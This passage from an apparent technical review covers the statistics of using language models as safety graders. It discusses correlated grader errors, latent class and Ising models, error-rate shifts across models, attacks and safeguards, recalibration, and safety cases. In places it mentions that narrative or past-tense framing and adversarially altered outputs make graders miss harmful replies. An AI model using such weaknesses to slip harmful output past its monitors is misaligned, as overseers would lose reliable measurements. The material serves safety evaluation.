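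Walter and Irwig expect clinicians with similar training to misclassify the same patients, which makes their error rates look too low and can make an independent colleague look less skilled. They note that their X-ray results are consistent with shared errors between readers 1 and 3, in which case reader 2 may be better than the estimates suggest.

### Nine graders, about two votes

People use panels of graders partly because of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If every voter is better than chance and votes independently, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how far the theorem applies to language models.

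The panel had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models classified 1,000 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer was the reference label.

For each model, Kohli recorded which pairs it got wrong and then calculated the correlation between these records for every two models. If k is the number of graders and φ the average correlation, the effective number of independent votes is

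n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Five models were equivalent to 1.96. At this correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of pairs, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli also simulated nine independent graders with the same error rates, allowing for some pairs being harder. Their majority would have been right about 94% of the time, so the real panel fell 22 points short. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent graders would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

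Choosing models from different developers did not prevent correlated errors. Model pairs from the same developer had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes. The Dawid-Skene algorithm was right on 70.7% of the pairs it labeled, slightly less often than a simple majority vote.

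Some of the correlation may come from the reference labels. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. If 55 people chose one answer and 45 another, nine models that sided with the 45 all count as wrong. Such disagreement can't explain all of the correlation, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

The results are similar for two other language inference datasets and for a test in which the models chose the better of two replies, where the panel was worth 1.99 votes. None of these tests measured how often graders miss dangerous outputs, so the figure of about two votes may not apply to safety graders. It may also differ for newer models. A tester can calculate the figure for any panel, but needs reference labels to know which verdicts are wrong.

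### Repeated verdicts from one grader

Running one grader several times on the same output seems an easy way to get the three verdicts that a latent class model needs. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this with seven open models. Each model judged the same 250 answers to reasoning questions, ten times per answer under each of three prompts. Here, a grader misses a failure when it accepts a wrong answer.

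The repeated verdicts were highly correlated. For the 150 answers from the easier of the study's two datasets, ten verdicts on an answer were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, calculated using the same formula with the correlation between repeats in place of φ.

Zhang and Martinez fitted a latent class model for each of 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, without using the human labels. The latent class model treats a grader's repeated verdicts on the same answer as independent. Its 95% interval for the share of failures missed never contained the value calculated from human labels, and it underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42 cases. A grader that always makes the same mistake on an answer gives ten matching verdicts, and this agreement raises the latent class model's estimate of the grader's accuracy.

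Their remedy is a beta-binomial model, in which each output has its own chance of being flagged. These chances average s for failures and f for acceptable outputs, and a correlation parameter, ρ, controls how widely they vary. If ρ is 0, every failure is equally likely to be flagged. If ρ is close to 1, the grader flags nearly every output either always or never.

The extra unknown raises the minimum number of repeats from three to five. On the easier dataset, 90% of the new intervals for the share of failures missed contained the true value, but the new intervals were 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with 4 for the model that assumed independence.

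The model also remains biased when the correlation is high. In simulations where the two error rates added up to 25 points, it underestimated the sum by about 10 points at a correlation of 0.75 and by about 19 points at 0.90. With the standard prompt on the easier dataset, six of the seven graders had correlations above 0.7. If the correlation is exactly 1, ten repeats give no more information than one verdict, which leaves one equation for three unknowns.

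### Modelling how graders depend on each other

A tester with several different graders can add their shared errors to the model. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists use for interacting magnets. For each true label, the probability of a set of verdicts is proportional to

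exp(Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ)

where the second sum covers every pair of graders. A higher hⱼ makes grader j more likely to flag an output. A positive Wⱼₖ makes graders j and k more likely to flag it together. Failures and acceptable outputs can have different values of h and W.

If W is the same for both, the best decision is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the shared errors. If W differs, the amount of agreement is also evidence. Suppose graders nearly always vote together on failures, usually to flag them but sometimes to pass them. On acceptable outputs, most graders pass and a steady minority flags. A near-unanimous pass is then a sign of failure, but a method that assumes independence would treat it as strong evidence that the output is acceptable. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in such cases this method keeps misclassifying a fixed share of failures, however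 many graders the tester adds.

They tested the model with six graders on three tasks, fitting it without labels and using human or benchmark labels only to measure its accuracy. On toxic comments, the model was right 79% of the time, compared with 72% for a weighted vote that assumed independence and 69% for a simple majority. The gains over the weighted vote were similar on the other two tasks. These figures measure how often the model labels individual outputs correctly, not how accurately it estimates a failure rate.

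The extra flexibility requires more graders. With three graders, the full model has 13 unknowns, but there are only seven free frequencies to estimate them from. The two counts first become equal with five graders, at 31 each.

Even with enough graders, the tester may choose the wrong form of dependence. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that this can bias the estimated sensitivity, false positive rate and prevalence. They also found that with few tests, measures of fit may not distinguish between models with different forms of dependence. In the example with graders A, B and C, a model that assumes independence and a model that lets A and B share errors both fit the data exactly, but the first gives a failure rate of 9.7% and the second gives 5%.

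*Latent Class Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of dependence are typically very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer. Most grader panels have fewer than ten graders. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* says that researchers should ideally decide in advance which tests depend on each other, based on how the tests work. Two blood tests for the same substance are an obvious example. It is harder to predict which language models will share errors. Kohli found that the developer's name was a poor guide.

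### A range instead of a number

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) makes no assumption about how graders' errors depend on each other. It proves that without outside information about accuracy, any failure rate from 0% to 100% is compatible with any set of verdicts. All the graders might produce the same pattern of verdicts for failures as for acceptable outputs, in which case the verdicts would provide no information about θ. Assuming that graders are at least as likely to flag failures as acceptable outputs doesn't help, because they could still be equally likely to flag both.

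Limits on a grader's error rates do narrow the range. Suppose a tester knows that the sensitivity is at least s_min and the false positive rate is at most f_max. The grader flags at least s_min of the failures, so p ≥ s_min θ. It flags at most all the failures and a share f_max of the rest, so p ≤ θ + f_max(1 − θ). Rearranging gives

(p − f_max)/(1 − f_max) ≤ θ ≤ p/s_min

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer give an example in which experts had labelled 65% of 1,000 responses as toxic and GPT-4 flagged 56.2%. They used the expert labels to calculate, with 95% confidence, that GPT-4's sensitivity was at least 75.5% and its false positive rate at most 17.7%. The toxic share must then be between 46.8% and 74.4%. Adding verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 didn't narrow this range, because GPT-4 was the most accurate of the three.

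The range is wide, but it remains valid however strongly the graders' errors are correlated. Since s_min is at most 1, the upper limit is never below the flagged rate, so the range can't show that failures are rarer than flags. When failures are rare, false alarms alone can keep the upper limit far above the true rate.

### What a small labelled sample adds

The limits in the toxicity example came from human labels, and labels can also make latent class models more reliable. NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* describes a follow-up by Albert and Dodd in which some patients also had a definitive test. Even when only a small percentage had one, the estimated error rates no longer depended much on how the tests' errors were assumed to be related.

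Zhang and Martinez found a similar benefit when they added labels for 10% of the answers to the beta-binomial model. For graders better than chance, the average error in the estimated proportion of correct answers fell from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. This probably overstates the benefit, because they chose the labelled answers to have about the same proportion correct as the full set. A tester couldn't do that without already knowing the proportion they were trying to estimate. The labels also didn't make the model better at identifying which answers were wrong.

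Labels can also reveal failures that every grader accepts. Among 100 randomly chosen outputs, people would find about 5 failures in system A and 15 in system B, although the graders' verdicts are identical. But if the hidden failures made up only 0.1% of outputs, the sample would have a 90% chance of containing none. By the rule of three, ruling out hidden failures at that rate would take about 3,000 labels.

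Once people have labelled a random sample, a tester who only wants the failure rate may not need a latent class model. PPI++ can combine the labels with a panel's verdicts without assuming anything about how the graders' errors are related. Zhang and Martinez acknowledge that such methods rely on fewer assumptions than their own.

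## Grader errors that change with the model, the attack and the safeguards

The corrections described so far treat a grader's sensitivity s and false positive rate f as fixed. Both are averages over the outputs used to measure them, so they can change when a developer tests another model, tries a new attack or adds a safeguard. A tester who applies old error rates to new outputs can rank the less safe of two systems as safer, even when the confidence interval is narrow.

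### Two kinds of shift

The system can fail more or less often on a new test than on the labelled sample, while the grader still catches the same share of failures (s) and wrongly flags the same share of acceptable outputs (f). Alternatively, s and f can change because the new outputs are easier or harder to judge.

Suppose people calibrate a grader on a system that fails 10% of the time and find that s is 90% and f is 6%. The tester then uses these values for a new test. The samples are large enough to ignore chance.

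| | Failure rate falls from 10% to 2% | f falls from 6% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rate | 7.7% | 10.8% |
| True failure rate | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| PPI | 3.3% | 6.4% |
| PPI++ | 5.9% | 7.8% |

Rogan-Gladen is exact in the first case because it uses only s and f, which haven't changed. PPI is wrong because it subtracts the labelled sample's gap between the flagged rate and the failure rate, which was 4.4 points, when the gap in the new test is 5.7 points. PPI++ is less accurate still because it relies more on the labelled sample's failure rate. Fiedler proves that PPI++ can use labels from another system without bias only if its weight λ is 1/(s − f), which makes it identical to the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

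In the second case every method is wrong. They all become correct again if people label a random sample of the new system's outputs, whichever kind of change has happened.

### How two models swap places

Suppose model A fails 2% of the time and model B fails 4%. The grader catches 90% of failures from both, but it wrongly flags 6% of A's acceptable outputs and only 2% of B's, perhaps because A discusses a danger before declining to help. The grader then flags 7.7% of A's outputs and 5.5% of B's, so the safer model looks worse. With 10,000 outputs from each model, the 95% interval for A's flagged rate minus B's runs from 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, even though A's true failure rate is 2 points lower.

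Correcting both rates with the same calibration doesn't help. Using A's error rates for both gives Rogan-Gladen estimates of 2.0% for A and −0.6% for B, and using B's gives 6.5% and 4.0%. Fiedler shows that when two systems share a calibration, f cancels and the corrected difference is the difference in flagged rates divided by J. A shared correction therefore keeps the original order and makes the gap look larger for any grader better than chance.

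If a tester borrows error rates that differ from the true ones by Δs and Δf (the new system's rates minus the borrowed ones), the error in the corrected failure rate is

[(1 − θ)Δf + θΔs] / J

where J comes from the borrowed rates. At a failure rate of 2%, a one-point change in f matters as much as a 49-point change in s.

A grader can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look worse when both fail equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems fail half the time and the grader is right on 80% of each system's outputs, yet it flags 46% of one system's outputs and 60% of the other's. These figures imply that s and f are 76% and 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. J is 0.6 for both systems, so comparing J wouldn't reveal the problem either.

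*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) compares every system with a fixed reference, partly so that errors common to all systems cancel. Its group of graders misses 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 37.9% of safe ones. The benchmark's documentation warns that these errors may vary between attacks, hazards and systems, and so may not cancel. Because the graders wrongly flag so many safe responses, even a modest relative change in that error rate between two systems would move their flagged rates by several percentage points.

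### Changing only the style

The clearest evidence that style alone can change a grader's error rates comes from an experiment in *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) that kept the content fixed. The experiment used 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses that people had already labelled. A language model rewrote each one as bullet points, as a news report and as a story, and people labelled the new versions. The new labels matched the originals on at least 99% of responses in every style, so a grader's error rates should have stayed the same.

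The stories caused the largest changes:

| Grader | Misses, original | Misses, story | False positives, original | False positives, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The HarmBench classifier flagged 55% of the original responses and 39% of the stories, although half of each set was harmful. A model that answers in narrative form would therefore appear much safer when graded by this classifier. The news style also doubled the classifier's miss rate, to 24%, while bullet points changed no grader's miss rate by more than two percentage points.

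Each percentage is based on 50 responses, so one response accounts for two percentage points. Llama Guard's small changes could be due to chance, but the HarmBench classifier's 12 extra misses are harder to attribute to chance. In a separate test, Eiras and colleagues altered the outputs to make the graders misclassify them, and WildGuard missed every harmful response.

### Differences between models and attacks

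Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects on a much larger scale in *Position*, first released in 2025. They ran ten attacks against 25 models, using 300 harmful requests, and graded all 5,269,564 replies with both the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT's grader. StrongREJECT consistently reported lower success rates, as expected from its stricter definition. Strictness alone should have produced a fairly steady gap between the graders, but the gap varied greatly, with discrepancies of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models, even among four models built from the same original.

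The study shows that the choice of grader can change which model or attack looks worse. Because no people labelled these replies, it can't show which grader was wrong or by how much.

A smaller case in the same paper does include human labels. On 313 harmful requests, an automated grader put the failure rate at about 12.5% for OpenAI's o1 and 21.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human review put the rates at 8% and 10%, and that difference is not significant (p ≈ 0.38). The grader overstated Claude's failure rate by about 11 percentage points and o1's by less than 5. Beyer and colleagues read the automated figures off a published chart, so they are approximate.

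More recent measurements also find differences:

- *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several turns, compared two graders with human labels on five models. Agreement between its GPT-based grader and people was especially low for DeepSeek and Qwen3. Two newer graders differed by about 30% in the attack success rates they gave DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.
- Timm and colleagues found that FAR.AI's grader wrongly flagged 4.6% of acceptable responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro but under 3% from every other model. The subject mattered more. False positives reached 7.6% for chemistry, and the grader missed only 11.4% of failures in cyberattacks, about a third of its rate in biology. Changing the mix of subjects would therefore change its overall error rates.
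- *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) checked a grader against people on four models. The average vulnerability was 0.477 according to the grader and 0.301 according to people. The grader called 212 refusals compliance and made the opposite mistake only 10 times.
- *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) found the reverse problem in small graders, which under-reported successful attacks more than twentyfold. Fictional and past-tense attacks led them to label harmful answers as evasion. Overall agreement hid this because most replies in the tests were refusals. Counting how often a grader uses each label costs nothing and can reveal a label that it almost never gives.

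### A sample chosen by another grader

*A Coin Flip for Safety* has the most human labels of the studies that vary both the model and the attack. It covers four open models, 100 harmful requests and five attacks: direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR. People rated replies from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers tested four graders on 2,746 replies, balanced so that half the replies for each combination of model and attack were harmful.

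The graders were only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. With direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 45% on Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on the larger Gemma model. Changing the cut-off wouldn't have fixed this. One grader, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's replies, depending on the attack.

People labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so these figures don't measure the graders' accuracy in an ordinary test. The selection removed most of the obvious refusals and kept harmless replies that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged, which other graders are likely to flag wrongly too. The labels also can't be used to estimate how many failures StrongREJECT missed, and they measure the other graders' sensitivity only on failures that it caught, a problem known as verification bias. The differences between models and attacks are more informative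 than the overall figures, although the selection may have affected some combinations more than others.

The paper's sample figures are also inconsistent. It gives the total as 6,642 in most places and 6,442 in one. It reports 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These counts add up to 6,642, but the percentages appear to be swapped. The paper also says replies become rarer towards the harmful end of the scale, which fits the counts. If the counts are right, only 22% of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample were real failures.

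The researchers suggest testing only on requests that graders find easy. Keeping the 41 easiest raised average accuracy to 70%. But the resulting failure rate applies only to those requests, and a model may fail more often on the ones left out.

### Correcting a success rate by its precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying each one by the grader's precision. If the measured success rate is 60% and 40% of the grader's flags are real, the corrected rate is 24%. The correction takes little work because it needs labels only for flagged outputs.

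For single outputs, multiplying the flagged rate by the precision gives sθ, the share of outputs that are failures the grader caught. This excludes false alarms but also leaves out the failures the grader missed, so it is a lower estimate of the failure rate.

The tester must also measure precision separately for each model and attack, because precision depends on the failure rate. If the grader flags 90% of failures (s) and 6% of acceptable outputs (f), its precision is 62.5% for a system that fails 10% of the time and 23% for one that fails 2% of the time. Using the 62.5% figure for the second system would give an estimated failure rate of 4.8%, more than twice the true 2%.

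An attack that makes many attempts at each request can produce several flagged replies. If a grader's precision (the fraction of flagged replies that are actually harmful) is a, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N flagged replies is harmful is 1 − (1 − a)ᴺ. With a precision of 22%, this is 22% for one flag, 71% for five and 92% for ten. Multiplying the success rate by 22% would therefore greatly understate the attack's success on requests with ten flagged replies. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. However, a grader may flag ten similar replies for the same bad reason, so reading them is safer than relying on the formula.

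### Borrowing another model's calibration

A company that has labelled 250 outputs from its current model would like to apply the grader error rates it estimated from them to its next model. Fiedler tested what happens when those rates differ between models, first in simulations and then on real answers.

The simulations compared two systems whose failure rates differed by five points. In one set of simulations, the grader's J was 0.3 for the first system and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the second. As the gap in J grew, the Rogan-Gladen comparison with shared calibration became steadily more biased. At the largest gap, it was more biased than the uncorrected comparison, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++, which used labels from both systems, remained comparatively stable.

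The real test used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Mistral Large graded the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without seeing their final answers. Gemma answered 23.4% of the biology questions wrong, and Qwen 28.2%. The shared calibration used labels for Qwen's answers only.

| Method | Gemma's failure rate minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
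| True difference | −4.8 points | – |
| No correction | +12.7 | +7.9 to +17.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's calibration | +33.0 | +19.4 to +49.3 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | +0.2 | −52.8 to +63.5 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −14.9 | −23.7 to −5.9 |

The correction made a wrong answer much worse. The grader's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, mostly because it flagged 25% of Gemma's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's. Separate Rogan-Gladen calibrations for each model removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ used no more labels in total than the shared calibration and got the direction right, but it overestimated the gap, and its interval narrowly missed the true value.

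Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J between models with a confidence interval, and treating a difference clearly above or below zero as a strong warning. This check can miss a problem, as it did on the mathematics questions. Gemma and Qwen were almost equally accurate, and the interval for their difference in J included zero. Yet the shared correction made Gemma's failure rate look 8.9 points higher than Qwen's, with an interval that excluded zero. The grader had wrongly flagged 11% of Gemma's correct answers and 5% of Qwen's, and the interval for that difference also excluded zero. Testers should therefore compare the models' s and f separately, especially f when failures are rare.

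### How safeguards change the outputs

A safeguard meant to reduce failures can also change what the remaining failures and the acceptable outputs look like. If the grader's errors change as a result, a before-and-after comparison mixes that change with the safeguard's effect.

Partial answers are one example. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained models to give whatever safe help they can instead of refusing. A larger share of the remaining unsafe responses were of low or negligible severity. That is an improvement, but it also moves failures closer to the border between safe and unsafe, where people disagree most and graders probably err most.

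Suppose a grader catches 95% of fully harmful answers and 60% of partly harmful ones. If 80% of a model's failures are fully harmful and the rest are partly harmful, the grader's sensitivity is 88%. If a safeguard reduces the fully harmful share to 20%, sensitivity falls to 67%. The grader would then find about a quarter fewer failures, even if the actual number had not changed.

A written rule for partial answers helps keep labels consistent. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a reply that refuses but then offers general principles counts as compliance only if those principles are concrete enough to advance the harmful request.

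Some safeguards stop a reply midway. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts such a reply as a failure if it had already given usable harmful help. It keeps repetitive or unclear replies in the total but counts them as neither refusal nor compliance, so a model can't appear safer by producing them. Testers can also cut replies off by limiting output length. Beyer and colleagues found no consistent standard for this limit and recommend grading the full reply.

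Other safeguards produce incoherent text. The Circuit Breakers defence, for example, trains a model to do this when it begins to write something harmful. Beyer and colleagues cite a finding by Hughes and colleagues that graders wrongly flag more outputs from models with this defence than from ordinary models, which would make the defence look weaker than it is. In another study, a grader flagged replies that contained only technical markers.

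An unfamiliar way of refusing can have the same effect. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which a rule-based grader and a GPT-4 grader both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe response for a harmful one. The researchers who noticed this mistake rarely saw it with other models.

Finally, a model may write something that looks like harmful help but is useless. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses the term "pseudo-compliance" for replies that announce a dangerous plan or program when the harmful substance is fake or missing. Whether such a reply is a failure depends on the criterion. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* could count an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions wouldn't work. If the criterion requires usable help, flagging the same reply would be a false alarm, and a safeguard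 that encouraged such replies would raise the grader's f.

Graders can have their own safeguards, which can stop them from judging a reply. The grader in *SomaliBench Eval* refused to judge 34 of 800 replies, 12 in English and 22 in Somali. An author who speaks Somali labelled those 34 by hand and found three failures, all in Somali. Dropping the 34 would have removed more Somali replies than English ones.

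### When the grader is updated

A vendor can update a grader, as happened at MagicSchool, or withdraw it. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, an upgrade within one model family changed scores by up to 13% of the scale, and one version became unavailable during the study.

An update can change how a grader ranks outputs as well as how lenient it is overall. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. The newer Qwen was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient. The new version of Mistral Small gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals, although it wrote a different explanation for each. As a result, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed.

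If a new grader version moves all scores by a similar amount, a tester can recalibrate the scale or cut-off. If it changes the order of the outputs, the old scores can't be converted to new ones, so the new version must regrade the old outputs. If it no longer distinguishes between outputs, the tester shouldn't use it for that task. The Mistral version failed on proposals but still worked on code reviews, so testers have to check a new version on the kind of output they are testing.

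Testers can detect such changes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled outputs that the current grader judges again at intervals. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses one to decide whether a fall in a product's scores comes from the product or the grader. Because the anchor outputs and their labels never change, only a change in the grader can shift its average disagreement with the human labels. If such a shift triggers an alarm before the main monitor does, or soon afterwards, the method identifies the grader as the cause. It did so correctly in all 60 runs with a real change of model version, and in 110 of 120 runs with a stricter grading prompt.

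Running an ordinary significance test after every new anchor verdict raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li therefore uses a test that stays valid no matter how often the tester checks the results.

An anchor set can't show that an unchanged grader makes more mistakes on a new model, because it contains none of that model's outputs. Testers need fresh labels on those outputs to detect the change.

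### A recalibration routine

The routine starts by recording everything that can affect the error rates: the tested model's version, its system prompt and safeguards, the output limit, the attack, and the grader's version and prompt. A change to the grader requires rerunning it on the anchor set, while a change to anything else requires new human labels.

For the anchor set, the tester compares the old and new verdicts on each output, separately for failures and acceptable outputs. Suppose that among 500 acceptable anchors, the new grader flags 14 that the old one passed and passes 4 that the old one flagged, which raises the false positive rate by two percentage points. If the update had no overall effect, each of the 18 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time. This calculation, McNemar's test, needs relatively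 few labels because it compares verdicts on the same outputs. About 800 acceptable anchors give an 80% chance of detecting an update that newly flags 1% of acceptable outputs and changes nothing else.

The anchors should include ordinary outputs as well as clear-cut examples. In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer Gemma looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on a specially built anchor set but only 0.11 stricter on a wider set of proposals.

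For a new model, attack or safeguard, people label a fresh random sample of outputs without seeing the grader's verdicts. The tester then compares s and f with the earlier values. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from r₁ to r₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each of the two samples needs about

m = 7.85 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

| Change | Labels needed in each sample |
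|---|---|
| f rises from 2% to 6% | 370 acceptable outputs |
| f rises from 2% to 4% | 1,140 acceptable outputs |
| f rises from 2% to 3% | 3,820 acceptable outputs |
| s falls from 90% to 80% | 200 failures |
| s falls from 90% to 70% | 60 failures |

Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 outputs by hand for each new attack or defence. A check of that size would expose a collapse like the one on Gemma's biology answers, but would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a rise in f from 2% to 6%. When failures are rare, testers usually have to check s on deliberately collected failures. These must come from the same model and configuration.

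A test that finds no change doesn't prove that the error rates are equal. To support that claim, the tester can set a margin and require the whole interval for the difference to lie inside it. *SafeStart* (2026), which studies a way of running models with less computation, treats a change in attack success rate as equivalent to zero if its 90% interval lies within three percentage points of zero. That margin would be too wide to justify using one calibration for two models that fail 2% and 4% of the time. If f is 2% for both, showing that the two values are within one point of each other takes about 3,400 labelled acceptable outputs per model. Yet labelling about 1,140 random outputs per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in failure rates without any grader.

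For a single comparison, it is therefore better to divide the labels between the two systems and use PPI++ for each than to try to justify a shared calibration. When both systems answer the same requests, people can also read both replies wherever the grader's verdict changed, as *SafeStart* did for two of its models. This shows how many of the apparent changes are real, but it misses any change in behaviour that left the verdict the same. Testers should also keep all old outputs so that a new grader can judge them before anyone compares this year's failure rate with last year's.

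## What graded tests can support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some aviation and defence standards require one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) describe the aim of such arguments as justifiable confidence in the top claim. For a chatbot, the top claim might be that fewer than one in 1,000 of its replies to the public contain dangerous medical advice. A low rate of flagged replies is evidence for this claim, but the argument also relies on several assumptions that the test doesn't check.

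### From verdicts to a claim

Suppose a grader judges 30,000 replies and flags 300. People read all 300, plus 3,000 chosen at random from the unflagged replies, and find none dangerous. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that people would label at most about 0.1% of the replies dangerous if they read them all.

| Step | Assumption | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1% of the test replies would be labelled dangerous | People measured the grader's misses on these outputs | The tester reused a miss rate from an earlier model |
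| At most 0.1% break the written criterion | The reference labels are sound | Hurried labellers overlooked wrong doses |
| This includes every kind of failure | No kind of failure is invisible to both the grader and the labellers | Neither recognises an invented drug interaction |
| At most 0.1% are dangerous | The criterion captures the harm | It covers wrong doses but not a failure to recommend urgent care |
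| At most 0.1% will be dangerous in use | The test conversations represent real ones | The public asks longer and vaguer questions |

If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the five assumptions and in the statistical limit, and the six doubts are independent, the assessor can be only 74% confident that all six hold. If the doubts are not independent, that confidence could be as low as 70%. To guarantee 95% overall, the assessor needs about 99.2% confidence in each. Grading more outputs helps only with the statistical limit.

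*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a safety case about cyber misuse, in which every claim had to be true for the argument to hold. It conjectures that very high confidence in the lowest-level claims would be hard to reach, especially where they involve judgments about the future. It also suggests that arguments with several independent lines of support might do better.

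### The perfect oracle in reliability assessment

Engineers who assess ordinary software have studied rare failures for decades, but their calculations usually assume that the tester notices every failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for some time without failing. If the assessor knows nothing else about it, it has a 50% chance of running for as long again without failing. Showing a median time to failure of a billion hours would therefore take a billion hours of testing without a failure.

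Other evidence can shorten the test only if it is very strong. To claim a median time to failure of a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing, an assessor must essentially believe the claim before the test begins. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that aircraft certification depends on this kind of prior confidence because testing alone would take well over 100 years, even with 1,000 copies of the system running.

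These calculations assume that if nobody saw a failure during a period, none occurred. Bishop and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, requiring the oracle to report a failure if and only if one occurs. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that the requirement is so strict because the claim depends on there being no failures at all, so missing even one would invalidate it.

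Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, relax this assumption. They call an oracle's sensitivity its "coverage" and define it for the inputs the software will meet in use. They replace θ with sθ in the formulas, as in the adjusted rule of three. This coverage can vary with the failure rate, but the tester must know what it is. Their formulas omit false alarms, which people must recognise by examining the flagged runs.

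The guidelines also show why a confidence limit differs from a prediction. An assessor who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely can be 99% confident, after 4,602 tests without a failure, that the rate is below 0.1%. The same starting assumption gives an 18% chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 uses, and a 99.5% chance in the next million. A safety case for a popular chatbot must therefore cover what happens when a reply is dangerous, as well as how rarely that should happen.

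### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian methods normally require an assessor to state a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people can do sensibly. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs. It then finds the most pessimistic set of probabilities consistent with them.

Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system's failure rate is below 0.05% and can say nothing more. The most pessimistic reading is that the rate is exactly 0.05% with probability 99%, and that otherwise the system fails every time. If y is the claimed limit and x is the doubt about it, the probability that the next use fails is at most

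x + y − xy

In this example, that is 1.05%, about 21 times the expert's limit. To lower the figure to 0.1% without testing, the expert would have to be 99.91% confident in a limit of 0.01%.

The first clean tests quickly lower the worst-case probability of failure because they rule out a system that always fails. This probability is 0.057% after 50 clean tests and 0.0504% after 1,000. But it can never fall below 0.05%, because the expert expressed no belief about lower rates.

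The figure can keep falling if the expert also assigns a probability to the system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable for a simple, carefully verified program, but it is much harder to justify for a language model. The expert could instead give a probability that the failure rate is below a much lower value, but people are poor at estimating such extreme probabilities.

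### Putting doubt about the oracle into the calculation

The same approach can handle doubt about the test. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies it to doubt about whether test results are independent. The model includes the probability that one failure will be followed by another. If that probability is 1, a system either fails or passes every test, so a long run of passes is no more informative than a single pass.

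In one example, the assessor allows a 5% chance that results are positively correlated. As clean tests accumulate, worst-case confidence in a failure rate below 0.01% rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao mention an incorrect oracle as one possible cause of such correlation, since it can miss a whole series of failures. They don't include the oracle's error rates in the model.

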